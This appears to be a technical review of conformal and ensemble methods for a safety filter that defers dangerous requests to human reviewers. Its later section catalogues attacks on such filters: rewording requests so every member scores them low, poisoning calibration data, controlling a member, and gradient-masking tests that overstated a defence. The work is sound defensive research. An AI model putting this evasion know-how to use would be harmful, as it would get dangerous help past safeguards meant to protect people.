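| Alarms needed to defer | Highest possible missed-danger rate | Rate if the members' misses are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 25% | 23% |

If all the members miss the same requests, the rate is 5% in every row. The measured correlations between models suggest that a real ensemble's rate would fall between 5% and the rate in the last column, but the builders can't tell exactly where without testing the vote itself.

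Making each member more cautious can restore the 95% guarantee. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) calibrates each set at α/2 before the vote, which also gives the guarantee within each class. For a majority vote of five members, an error limit of 3% per member is enough, since 3% × 5/3 = 5%. *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) instead divides the permitted error among the members and keeps only labels that appear in every set. With five members at 1% each, the system defers only when all five raise an alarm, and it misses at most 5% of dangers. Members with better scores could get a different share.

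These corrections protect against the worst case, so they often make the system more cautious than necessary. Merging also discards information, because a score just below a member's threshold counts the same as a score of 0. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) cites earlier work showing that combining scores preserves more information than combining prediction sets.

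Builders who want to count alarms can still do so with a single calibration. They can put the members' scores on a common scale, use the third-highest as the pooled score, and set its threshold on the 99 dangerous examples. This gives a majority vote with the full 95% guarantee.

Merging is useful when the scores aren't available. A supplier may return only a verdict, or several organisations may hold private data and share only their prediction sets. Gasparin and Ramdas designed their method for such cases, and it needs no information about how each member produced its set. It can also combine the results of repeating one method on different random splits of the same data. Gasparin and Ramdas expect the coverage of such votes to be closer to 95% than to 90%. Picking one member's set at random also keeps the 95% guarantee, but it doesn't use the other four sets.

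### Language models that decline to answer

Researchers have applied these methods to language models mainly in question answering. In an early example, *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers from a Gemini Pro model and asked the model which matched. The system abstained if too few answers agreed, and conformal risk control set the minimum number of matching answers.

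The conformal guarantee limits, on average, the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. It applies because that share cannot rise as the system abstains more. The error rate among the answers users see can be higher than the limit. If the limit is 5% and the system answers half the questions, up to 10% of its answers can be wrong.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) limited the error rate among the answers their system gave. The system used language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer. It estimated a model's confidence by prompting it several times with examples of different people's preferences and averaging the results. If a small model was not confident enough, the system passed the question to a larger one, and it abstained if the largest wasn't confident enough either. Jung and colleagues set the confidence thresholds using fixed-sequence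 testing with an exact binomial bound.

In one test, Jung and colleagues compared summaries of online posts. They used 500 calibration examples and required 90% agreement with people, allowing a 10% chance of missing that target. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Share of comparisons judged | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
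| GPT-4, using its own confidence with a threshold of 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold chosen by observed agreement | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, threshold chosen by exact bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two rows show why the bound matters. A threshold that just meets the target on the calibration set misses it on new data about half the time. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs and judged almost as many comparisons, even though weaker models made more than half of its judgments. The models are old, but the guarantee does not depend on which models the builders use.

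In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin had seven runs of models from different families each judge every quotation in a set from the Qur'an and the Hadith. The system took the majority verdict and abstained when too many runs disagreed. They set the permitted level of disagreement using a Clopper–Pearson bound, corrected for trying several thresholds. When the system abstained on 44% of quotations, 94% of its remaining verdicts were correct. At 14% abstention, it beat the best published score, but the comparison was indirect because the published scores came from test data whose labels weren't public.

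More recent methods try to abstain less. They use the fact that selective risk is at most α exactly when the average of the following points is at most 0:

- 1 − α for each wrong answer;
- −α for each right answer;
- 0 for each abstention.

With a limit of 15%, about 5.7 right answers offset one wrong answer. *LEC* (2025) uses this constraint to control expected risk instead of calculating a worst-case bound. It also covers systems that pass questions from one model to another, calibrating both thresholds together.

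Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, combined this constraint with a version of conformal risk control. With a 15% limit on the error rate, the average was 14.3% on questions about conversations and 13.8% on medical questions. The system answered 46.2% of the questions about conversations and 58.7% of the medical questions, 6.1 and 7.4 percentage points more than with Hoeffding's bound. A Clopper–Pearson bound would have been a harder baseline to beat. The method's guarantee is only asymptotic. It holds as the calibration set grows, but Lin and Dong give no bound for a set of a particular size.

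In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured confidence from changes in a model's internal activity. On average across six datasets, 75% of the answers the model gave were correct. Their method also gives a lower limit on this accuracy, but they prove it by treating the share of correct answers in the calibration set as the model's true accuracy. That share is only an estimate, so the limit is approximate when the calibration set is small.

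### When the model is wrong too often

If a model makes more errors than the limit permits, it has to abstain on some questions however good its confidence score is. Let μ be its error rate when it answers everything, and let p be the share of questions it answers after calibration. At most a share α of those answers can be wrong. At worst, it would have been wrong on every question it declined. Therefore

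μ ≤ αp + (1 − p),

and rearranging gives

share of abstentions ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

Suppose a model is wrong on 30 of 100 questions and the limit on its error rate among the questions it answers is 10%. It must abstain on at least 22% of the questions, because even a perfect confidence score, which removes only wrong answers, would have to remove about 22 to leave 8 errors among 78 answers.

Kotte calculated this minimum for open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On a test of finding names in news text, the largest model had an error rate of 24%, so it had to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs to meet a 10% error limit. The smallest had an error rate of 42% and a minimum of 35.6%. On one set of factual questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average and had to abstain on at least 78% of the questions to meet the same limit.

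Real confidence scores require more abstention than this, and often no threshold can be certified. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit. At strict limits, Hoeffding's bound certified a threshold in 51 of them, while a bound that accounts for variance did so in 72 and a method based on sequential betting in 80. Combining several confidence scores ranked answers slightly better but did not increase the number of certified combinations. Pooling scores before calibration is therefore safe but doesn't always help.

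Builders can estimate μ from a few hundred labelled answers before calibrating. If the minimum abstention rate is more than their reviewers can handle, they need a better model or a looser limit. For the danger filter, the formula gives a minimum of zero, because only 0.1% of requests are dangerous. The number of requests the filter must defer depends almost entirely on how well the pooled score separates dangerous requests from harmless ones.

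### A guarantee is only as good as its labels

All these methods assume that the calibration labels are correct. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the labels are wrong. Their system turns questions into database queries. For each question, a model writes 50 queries, and the system groups those that return the same result. It answers with a query from the largest group, or abstains if that group is too small. Conformal risk control sets the minimum size so that the system answers wrongly on at most 10% of all questions.

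The usual way to label a query is to run it on one database and compare its result with the expected one. A wrong query can pass this check by luck. When Liu and colleagues checked the same answers on several databases, the measured risk rose by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points. The stricter check made mistakes too. When an AI model audited the answers that passed on the single database but failed the stricter check, it found a real error in only about a quarter of them.

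Two database experts then judged the answers of two models without seeing either set of labels. By their judgment, systems calibrated to a 10% limit had risks of 20.0% and 17.2%. The experts also rejected 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that the stricter check had accepted. A larger calibration set would not have fixed this, because it would have contained the same kinds of labelling errors.

A danger filter faces a similar problem if a language model labels its calibration set. Suppose the labelling model marks 10 of every 100 dangerous requests as harmless, so only the other 90 enter the calibration set as dangerous. The system then misses 5% of those 90, or 4.5 requests. If its members make the same mistakes as the labelling model, it also misses the 10 mislabelled requests. The true missed-danger rate is then 14.5%, although the rate measured on the calibration data is 5%.

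Such labels can also make a score look better than it is. Liu and colleagues found that, in all 16 combinations they tested, scores based on grouping queries did better when the labels came from the same databases used to form the groups. They recommend evaluating a score with labels from a source that was not used to build it. For the danger filter, people, or at least models unrelated to the members, should therefore label the calibration set, including a sample of requests that every member scored low.

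## Keeping the threshold valid when inputs change

A conformal threshold limits missed dangers to 5% only while new dangerous requests resemble the calibration examples. The more the scores of dangerous requests shift, the more the missed-danger rate can rise. One measure of the shift is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any set of scores. A distance of 0.10 means that 10% of dangerous requests would need different scores to turn the old distribution into the new one. At worst, the system used to catch all of that 10% and now misses all of it, so the missed-danger rate rises from 5% to 15%. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* that no smaller bound holds for every shift of a given size.

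The stricter the limit, the larger the relative effect of a shift in inputs. With a limit of 0.1%, a distance of only 0.01 raises the possible missed-danger rate to 1.1%, eleven times the limit. At ten dangerous requests a day, a shift of that size changes one request every ten days, which no one is likely to notice.

Small shifts in the inputs are hard to avoid. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites researchers who built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Published models still lost 3% to 15% accuracy on one and more than 11% on the other. Cauchois and colleagues also computed 95% conformal intervals on nine datasets, then reweighted the test data slightly along its main direction of variation. Coverage often fell below 95%, sometimes far below.

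### Three kinds of change

The effect of a shift depends on what has changed.

| Change | Pooled score | Conformal threshold | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mix of familiar requests | Same for each request, but may need a new base-rate correction | Fails if the kinds of danger that the system often misses become more common | Same for each request |
| New kinds of request, same definition of danger | May be wrong | No guarantee | Rises only if the members react differently |
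| New definition of danger | Same, so wrong wherever the definition changed | Fits the old definition | Same |

Suppose dangerous requests become three times as common, 30 in 10,000 instead of 10, but are of the same kinds as before. The 5% limit still holds because the builders calibrated on dangerous requests alone. However, the system may now miss 1.5 a day instead of 0.5. The pooled probabilities are also too low, since a request that scores 0.10 now has a 25% chance of being dangerous.

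The limit on the miss rate can fail when the mix of dangerous requests changes. Suppose the system misses 40% of dangerous requests in regional slang and about 3.2% of the others. If slang makes up 5% of dangerous requests, the overall miss rate is about 5%. If slang's share rises to 20%, the overall miss rate rises to about 10.5%, even though the system treats each request as before.

A new definition of danger is the hardest change to detect. If a company decides that questions about a newly banned drug are dangerous, the requests look the same as before, so the members still give them low scores and agree as much as they did. Ai and Ren (2024) stress in *Not all distributional shifts are equal* that unlabelled data can reveal a change in the inputs but not a change in how inputs relate to labels. The builders have to relabel their examples, including those previously labelled harmless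 that now count as dangerous.

### Weighting the calibration examples

If the inputs have changed but the definition of danger has not, the builders can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble current traffic. Each example's weight should be the *likelihood ratio*, which is the share of such requests in current traffic divided by their share during calibration. In the slang example, the weight is 0.20/0.05 = 4 for slang and 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84 for everything else.

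The new request gets a weight too. The threshold is the highest calibration score for which

(weight of the examples scoring below it + weight of the new request) / (total weight) ≤ α.

In the earlier calibration set of 99 dangerous requests, the lowest scores were 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.11. Suppose five of the 99 are in slang, including the one that scored 0.03, and the total weight is about 99 before adding the new request. The threshold falls from 0.11 to 0.05 for a new request in ordinary English, and to 0.03 for one in slang. Any new request with a weight above 5.2 would account for more than the allowed 5% of the total weight by itself, so the system would always defer it.

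Ai and Ren describe a way to estimate the weights without labels. The builders train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a request a 0.8 probability of being new, the request's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The builders can apply these weights to the dangerous examples as long as what counts as dangerous hasn't changed and the examples came from the old traffic. Handwritten test requests don't meet the second condition.

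Errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. According to Ai and Ren's theorem, the loss of coverage is at most half the average error in the weights, so an average error of 0.1 could turn a 5% limit into 10%. Weighting also cannot make up for kinds of input missing from the calibration set. If the set contains no slang, for example, no choice of weights will show how the members score slang.

### Allowing for the worst case

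Builders who can't estimate the shift can choose a maximum size for it and set a threshold that is safe for every shift up to that size. If they measure the shift by total variation distance, they subtract the maximum distance from the allowed rate of missed dangers. To keep that rate below 5% for distances up to 0.03, they calibrate for 2%. With the same 99 examples, this lowers the threshold from 0.11 to the second-lowest score, 0.05.

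Aolaritei and colleagues also allow every score to move a little. If each dangerous request might score up to 0.01 lower, in addition to the 3% that may change completely, the threshold drops by another 0.01, to 0.04. If the distance is as large as the limit, the only safe choice is to defer everything, so a limit of 0.1% leaves almost no room for this kind of protection.

Cauchois and colleagues measure shifts by how much the likelihood ratio varies. In one version of their method, a missed-danger rate of m can rise to at most

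m + √(V · m(1 − m)),

where V is the variance of the likelihood ratio. With V = 0.2, a rate of 5% can rise to 14.7%, much as it does with a total variation distance of 0.10. A rate of 0.1% can rise only to 1.5%, compared with 10.1% at that distance, because making rare misses common would require extreme likelihood ratios. The price is that this measure excludes anything that had no chance of occurring during calibration, which the method of Aolaritei and colleagues allows.

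To protect the 5% limit against V = 0.2, the builders have to calibrate for 0.86%, which takes at least 115 dangerous examples instead of 19. They also have to choose V, and Cauchois and colleagues describe their own method of estimating a plausible shift as heuristic. Ai and Ren make calibration less demanding by combining the two repairs. They weight the examples to correct for changes in the inputs and use a worst-case allowance only for changes in the labels, which no one can estimate from unlabelled data.

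### Separate thresholds for separate groups

If the system misses at most 5% of dangers in every group, it misses at most 5% in any mix of those groups. Setting a separate threshold for each group to meet this limit therefore keeps the overall miss rate within 5% when the mix changes. This doesn't require estimating the new proportions, but the system must be able to identify each request's group when it arrives.

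*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. The goal was to keep the error rate on answered questions below 10%, with at most a 5% chance of failure. Easy, medium and hard questions each made up a third of the calibration set. In the test set, half the questions were hard, a third were medium and a sixth were easy.

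| Model | Trials over the limit, one threshold | Trials over the limit, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

Shift doesn't explain all these failures, because the single threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials without any shift. The definition of "hard" was also partly circular, since it came from the same uncertainty score that the threshold used. When the researchers measured difficulty with a different model's score, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, and separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

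The paper's full method adds a guarantee that covers all groups at once. It divides the permitted chance of failure among the groups and tries the most specific threshold first. If that threshold doesn't allow an answer, the method tries a broader one, calibrated on the questions that the specific thresholds left unanswered. In 500 trials without shift, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B never exceeded the limit. But abstentions rose from 15% to 52% of questions for Qwen3-4B and from 31% to 53% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-3-4B, whose confidence scores were poor, abstained on 92%.

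### Abstaining on unfamiliar tasks

Groups don't help with a kind of request that no one anticipated. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well certified thresholds hold up in that situation. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, to choose from a list of options on four familiar tasks, then tested them on nine shifted ones. These included bank queries with 77 possible topics, news with different proportions of each subject, and reworded options. They trained each model three times, giving 27 tests per model.

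One abstention rule used logistic regression to predict errors from the model's probabilities and the number of options. The researchers set its threshold with learn-then-test, using familiar data and two deliberately different datasets. The table compares this rule with two others at a 10% limit on the error rate among answered inputs.

| Abstention rule | Tests over the limit (0.6B, 4B) | Inputs answered (0.6B, 4B) | Average error rate (0.6B, 4B) |
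|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score, certified threshold | 5, 3 | 37.9%, 55.8% | 6.4%, 4.8% |
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 15, 5 | 43.4%, 55.5% | 16.0%, 7.7% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14, 9 | 53.6%, 73.8% | 24.5%, 12.1% |

The conformal sets were at a disadvantage because they guarantee coverage, not a limit on errors among answered inputs. Comparing the first two rows is fairer and suggests that a better score can matter as much as a better guarantee. Saeed and colleagues think a threshold on the highest probability doesn't transfer well between tasks with very different numbers of options.

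Even the best of these rules abstained much more often when inputs shifted. The smaller model's abstention rate rose from 41% on familiar inputs to 62% on shifted ones, and the larger model's rose from 11% to 44%. On some tasks no threshold could have helped much, because the smaller model was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even on the 5% of decisions it was most confident about.

Saeed and colleagues also tried setting one threshold on the familiar data and another on the two deliberately different datasets, then using the stricter one. This reduced the failures to 3 and 2 of 27, and the models answered only 3 to 4 percentage points fewer inputs. They found this rule after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data, but it would be easy to use in a danger filter. No method guarantees a limit for shifts that the calibration data don't represent.

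### Adjusting the threshold during use

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, take a different approach, which is to correct the threshold after each mistake. *Adaptive conformal inference* replaces the fixed limit α with a working limit that changes after every labelled example:

new working limit = old working limit + γ(α − err).

In the danger filter, err is 1 if the system missed the latest dangerous request and 0 if it caught the request. The step size γ sets how fast the system reacts. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working limit from 5% to 4.05%, which lowers the threshold from 0.11 to 0.09 with the same 99 examples. Each catch raises the working limit by 0.05 percentage points, so 19 catches cancel one miss.

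This keeps the long-run missed-danger rate near 5% under any shift, because if the rate stayed higher, the working limit would keep falling until the system deferred everything and missed nothing. After T labelled dangerous requests, the actual rate is within about 1/(γT) of the target, so it can take a long time to get close when danger is rare. With γ = 0.01 and ten dangerous requests a day, the rate could still be 10 percentage points off after 100 days. A γ of 0.1 would reduce that to 1 point, but a single miss would then make the system defer everything until it had caught about 11 more dangerous requests.

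*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports that γ should be larger when the right working limit changes faster. It also points out that much of the original theory compares new scores with a fixed reference set, but builders would want to use the most recent data when inputs shift.

A danger filter has a more basic problem. Reviewers label only deferred requests, so they never see the dangers the filter misses. If the builders applied the update rule to these labels, err would always be 0 and the working limit would only go up. At ten dangerous requests a day, the limit would double from 5% to 10% in about 11 days, and the system would defer less and less while recording no misses.

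Several methods work with incomplete labels, but most still need some sign of an error. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a setting in which the system learns the true label only if its prediction set contains it. A missing label therefore reveals a mistake, whereas an unlabelled request in the danger filter could be harmless or dangerous. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, but a user who has received dangerous help has little reason to report it.

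Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, deal with the problem directly. In their setting, the system either makes a prediction or asks for the label, never both. Their method asks about a small random share of inputs, whatever their scores, and uses those labels to estimate how every candidate threshold would have done. If it asks about 1% of inputs, each label counts for 100. Over T inputs, it asks about a share of T^(−1/3), and the expected coverage falls short of a chosen level by at most

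(2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where M is the number of candidate thresholds.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on safety prompts with a small classifier that chose between "safe" and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79% on ordinary prompts to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. With labels for about 5% of prompts, the method produced somewhat larger prediction sets than adaptive conformal inference at similar coverage. The difference was small, considering that adaptive conformal inference used labels for every prompt.

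The method is less promising for a filter that looks for rare dangers. For a million requests over 100 days, it would require 100 random reviews a day, half of the reviewers' capacity. With 32 candidate thresholds, the guarantee would still fall 4.7 percentage points short. The guarantee also covers all requests together, so a system could meet it and still miss every dangerous request. The random reviews would find only about 10 of the 1,000 dangerous requests, too few to set a strict limit on missed dangers.

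### Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement between models can be measured without labels, so it is an attractive warning sign that the inputs have shifted. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large-scale comparison of how shift affects the accuracy and calibration of uncertainty methods. Later researchers cite it as evidence that a model well calibrated on familiar data can become poorly calibrated after a shift.

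Disagreement between models can rise when inputs degrade, even if a single model's confidence stays nearly the same. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) describes a test of three copies of a network, trained from different random starting points, on 271 artificially corrupted brain scans. Disagreement rose by about 23% under severe bias (a distortion of image brightness) and by 31% under severe blur, while a single network's confidence barely changed. However, as the corruption got worse, disagreement became a less accurate guide to where the errors were in the scan.

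Agreement can also help predict accuracy on a whole dataset. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), it had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 with accuracy on two shifted image datasets, even though the models were badly calibrated on both. Some methods search for a second model that agrees with the original on old data but disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. If such a model exists, the old data don't determine the right answers on the new inputs. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual training objectives for this search can fail to find the largest disagreement, which would make a shift look less harmful than it is. The paper proposes an objective that corrects this.

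Disagreement is still not a good way to choose individual requests for review. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members on a stream in which 40% of the inputs came from a shifted group with more scattered scores, and reviewers could check 10% of all inputs. Ranking inputs by disagreement alone caught a share of the ensemble's errors that was 13 to 65 percentage points lower than ranking them by the entropy of the average prediction. A score that used the simulation's true structure to combine confidence with scatter beat entropy by at most 3.7 points.

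In the simulation, each member's output combines the truth, an error that all members share and an individual error. Scatter, the disagreement between members, reflects only the individual errors, and averaging already removes most of those in a large ensemble. The remaining error is mostly the shared one, which scatter can't measure. For scores from one of the simulated settings, Bernardino and Aparicio's formula implies that scatter can change the estimated chance of an error by at most 13 percentage points with five members and 2 points with 30. The simulation used no trained models and equal numbers of each class, so the exact figures won't apply to a danger filter.

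Members that share the same errors can agree confidently on an unfamiliar request. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns neural networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that measuring disagreement does not involve comparing the input with the training data. The risk is greatest when members trained on much the same text receive a dangerous request that looks like a common harmless one. Suppose a drug gets a new street name that is also the name of a sweet. Five members whose training data predate the new name might give a request for the drug scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02.

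Measuring how far a request is from the training data would not reliably fix this, since the request for "sweets" is close to thousands of ordinary ones. Unfamiliar requests are also often easy. In tests by Saeed and colleagues, distance from familiar data predicted errors hardly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. Adding distance to their risk score increased the number of tests that went over the limit. Distance was more useful for detecting that the stream of inputs had changed.

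### Detecting a shift and responding to it

Saeed and colleagues compared several detectors on streams of 200 familiar inputs followed by 200 that were partly or wholly shifted. One kind added up small deviations in distance or predicted risk and raised an alarm when the total reached a set level. It raised an alarm in 97% to 100% of streams, on average within 13 inputs, when all the later inputs came from a new subject area or included requests that fitted none of the options. It almost never detected a change in the proportions of familiar classes, but a test that counted the model's predicted labels detected 95% to 99% of those changes, after about 36 inputs.

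A danger filter would take much longer to detect a change in the share of dangerous requests. In the running example, the system defers 209 requests a day, and that number typically varies by about 14 by chance. If dangerous requests doubled from 10 to 20, the queue would grow by only 9. Reviewers would be more likely to notice, because the number of dangerous requests they confirm would rise from 9 to 18.

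The builders can combine these signals in a routine:

1. Treat every planned change as a shift. This includes a new version of a member, a new prompt, a new market and a new policy. In the study of group thresholds, asking a model to reason step by step raised its error rate to 20.3% under a threshold meant to keep it below 10%. Recalibration brought it down to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.
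2. Every day, compare the new requests with those from the calibration period. Check whether a classifier can tell them apart, and compare the distribution of pooled scores, the average disagreement and the number of dangers that reviewers confirm.
3. Set the alarm levels on ordinary past days. Four independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each would raise an alarm on 19% of ordinary days. At 0.25% each, that falls to 1%.
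4. After an alarm, switch to a stricter threshold prepared in advance. If the queue becomes too long, refuse the riskiest requests or suspend the affected service.
5. Have people label recent requests, including some that the system answered, and find out what changed. If the inputs changed, reweight the examples or add a group. If the definition of danger changed, relabel the calibration set.
6. Go back to normal operation only after recalibrating on recent examples and checking the new threshold on others.

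The stricter threshold can reduce violations but doesn't restore the guarantee. On general-knowledge questions, when Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold after an alarm, the share of streams over the 10% limit fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. In one other case, the share rose from 20% to 38% because the few inputs the model still answered were no safer.

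Recalibration takes enough labelled examples to be worth planning for. When Llama-3.1-8B was moved to a new set of questions in the group-threshold study, 25 labelled examples were too few to certify any threshold. The model could answer 28% of questions with 50 examples, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500, about as many as with a full calibration set. After updating their models on new tasks, Saeed and colleagues set a new threshold for each kind of input with 160 examples, but the smaller model's error rate across the original familiar tasks was still 11.6%, above the 10% limit. The danger filter needs at least 19 dangerous examples for a 5% limit. Two days of new traffic would provide that many if someone found them all, but the system has probably answered some of them without a review.

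## Protecting the decision against chosen inputs

The fixes for distribution shift assume that no one chooses the new inputs to defeat the system. An attacker chooses them for that purpose, and may also tamper with the calibration data or one of the models.

### What an attacker may aim at

| Aim | What the attacker does | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Words a dangerous request so that every member confidently scores it low | Members fail on different requests, and new requests are exchangeable with the calibration examples |
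| Poisoning | Corrupts examples or labels in the calibration set | The calibration set represents real dangerous requests |
| Control of a member | Makes one member return whatever score suits the attacker | Every score reflects the request |
| Forced deferrals | Makes harmless requests score high | Reviewers have time for every request the system defers |

The user who rewrote a poisoning question as a scene from a crime novel was attempting evasion. Conformal thresholds are easy to evade. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that a change to the input too small for people to notice can break exchangeability, and the prediction sets may then miss the true label.

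An attacker who forces deferrals fills the human review queue but does not break the limit on missed dangers. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an equivalent attack that makes prediction sets as large as possible without knowing the defender's threshold. In a danger filter, the largest set is {dangerous, harmless}, which triggers a deferral. An attacker may not need a sophisticated method, because openly dangerous requests also reach the queue. Automatically refusing requests above an upper threshold keeps the openly dangerous ones away from reviewers, and limiting deferrals per account slows down the other attacks.

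### CrossMax, a pooling rule designed for attacks

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, designed a pooling rule called CrossMax for image classifiers under attack. A classifier gives each class a *logit*, a raw score that a standard formula turns into a probability. If the ensemble averages the logits, an attacker can concentrate on one member and push a single logit so high that it decides the result. CrossMax limits this in three steps:

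1. For each member, subtract its highest logit from all its logits. Its favourite class now has a value of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any member now gives it. The best value for every class is now 0.
3. For each class, take the median over the members, and choose the class with the highest median.

When some members are known to be weaker than others, step 3 uses the k-th highest value instead of the median, with k = 3 in the main experiments. In this invented example, an attacker has pushed up one member's logit for "car" on a picture of a cat:

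| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacked member | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Average | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The average picks "car" and CrossMax picks "cat". A plain median of the logits would also pick "cat" here, but it did little better than the average in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's tests. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and let an attacker change each colour value by up to 4 of its 255 levels. The ensemble then classified 4% of images correctly without the two subtractions, 22% with them, and 0% with them in reverse order.

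In the paper's main comparison for these ten networks, CrossMax was right 17 times as often as ordinary ensembling. The text gives this figure for changes of up to 8 levels, but a caption gives it for 6. The ratio is so large partly because the ordinary ensemble was right on almost no images.

The paper's best result came from a more elaborate system. Each network received several blurred and noisy copies of the image at once, and CrossMax pooled the predictions of that network's intermediate layers, an arrangement called a *self-ensemble*. Three self-ensembles pooled together classified 90% of images correctly without an attack and 72% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, with changes of up to 8 levels. A single self-ensemble reached 53% under attack. The test used only 128 images, so the 72% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

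The two subtractions would not help a filter that only chooses between "dangerous" and "harmless". With two classes and an odd number of members, CrossMax always returns the majority verdict, apart from ties. If the members disagree, each class gets the top score from at least one member, so its best value is 0 after step 1 and step 2 changes nothing. The class that most members score highest then has a median of 0, and the other class has a negative median.

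### Why the first test misled

In November 2024, other researchers reported that they had broken this defence. The corrected version of their report, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, gives these results for attacks that stay within 8 levels:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 64% |
| AutoAttack, the original test | 62% | 48% |
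| Attacks designed for this defence | 11% | 14% |

The original test made the defence look stronger than it is because of *gradient masking*. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image increases the error fastest. This defence adds random noise to each image, and CrossMax makes the result jump when the median comes from a different member. Both effects make the gradient point in unhelpful directions, so the search gets stuck even though there are nearby images that fool the classifier.

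Zhang and colleagues got around this by searching for images that fooled a version of the defence that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then testing those images on the real defence. This change cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54% to 33%, so much of CrossMax's apparent benefit had come from hindering the search for fooling images. They also ran the original test on a classifier rebuilt so that every image had a fooling image nearby. The test found one only 60% of the time, so this check would have revealed the test's weakness in advance.

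The first version of the report gave an accuracy near zero, but its attack ran in stages and mistakenly let each stage use the full allowance again. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the problem to the code and found changes of up to 160 levels instead of 8. Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger self-ensemble under correctly limited attacks. Zhang and colleagues did not test the three pooled self-ensembles behind the 72% figure, because those models were not public. The defence therefore keeps some robustness, but far less than the first test suggested.

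Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, report that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to attacks that take the defence into account.

### When all the members move together

CrossMax, the median and the trimmed mean all limit the influence of outliers, but if an attack moves every model's score in the same direction, there is no outlier. Suppose a rewritten request lowers all five models' danger scores from about 0.60 to about 0.05. Every pooling rule that stays between the lowest and highest score then returns about 0.05, and disagreement is close to zero.

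*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) combined the votes of 50 noisy copies of a network on each image. The vote was about 8 percentage points more accurate than a single copy under weak attacks, but less accurate under strong ones, probably because most copies were then wrong and outvoted the few that were right by chance.

*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) compares the median with the average in robot control. The robot repeatedly predicts its next few movements, so seven or eight predictions cover each moment, and the standard method averages them. Jiang corrupted some of the camera images behind these predictions. At 53,704 moments, some but fewer than half of the predictions were corrupted. The median always stayed within the range of the uncorrupted predictions at these moments, while the average fell outside it 81% to 93% of the time. In the most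 favourable case, switching to the median raised the success rate from 34% to 68%.

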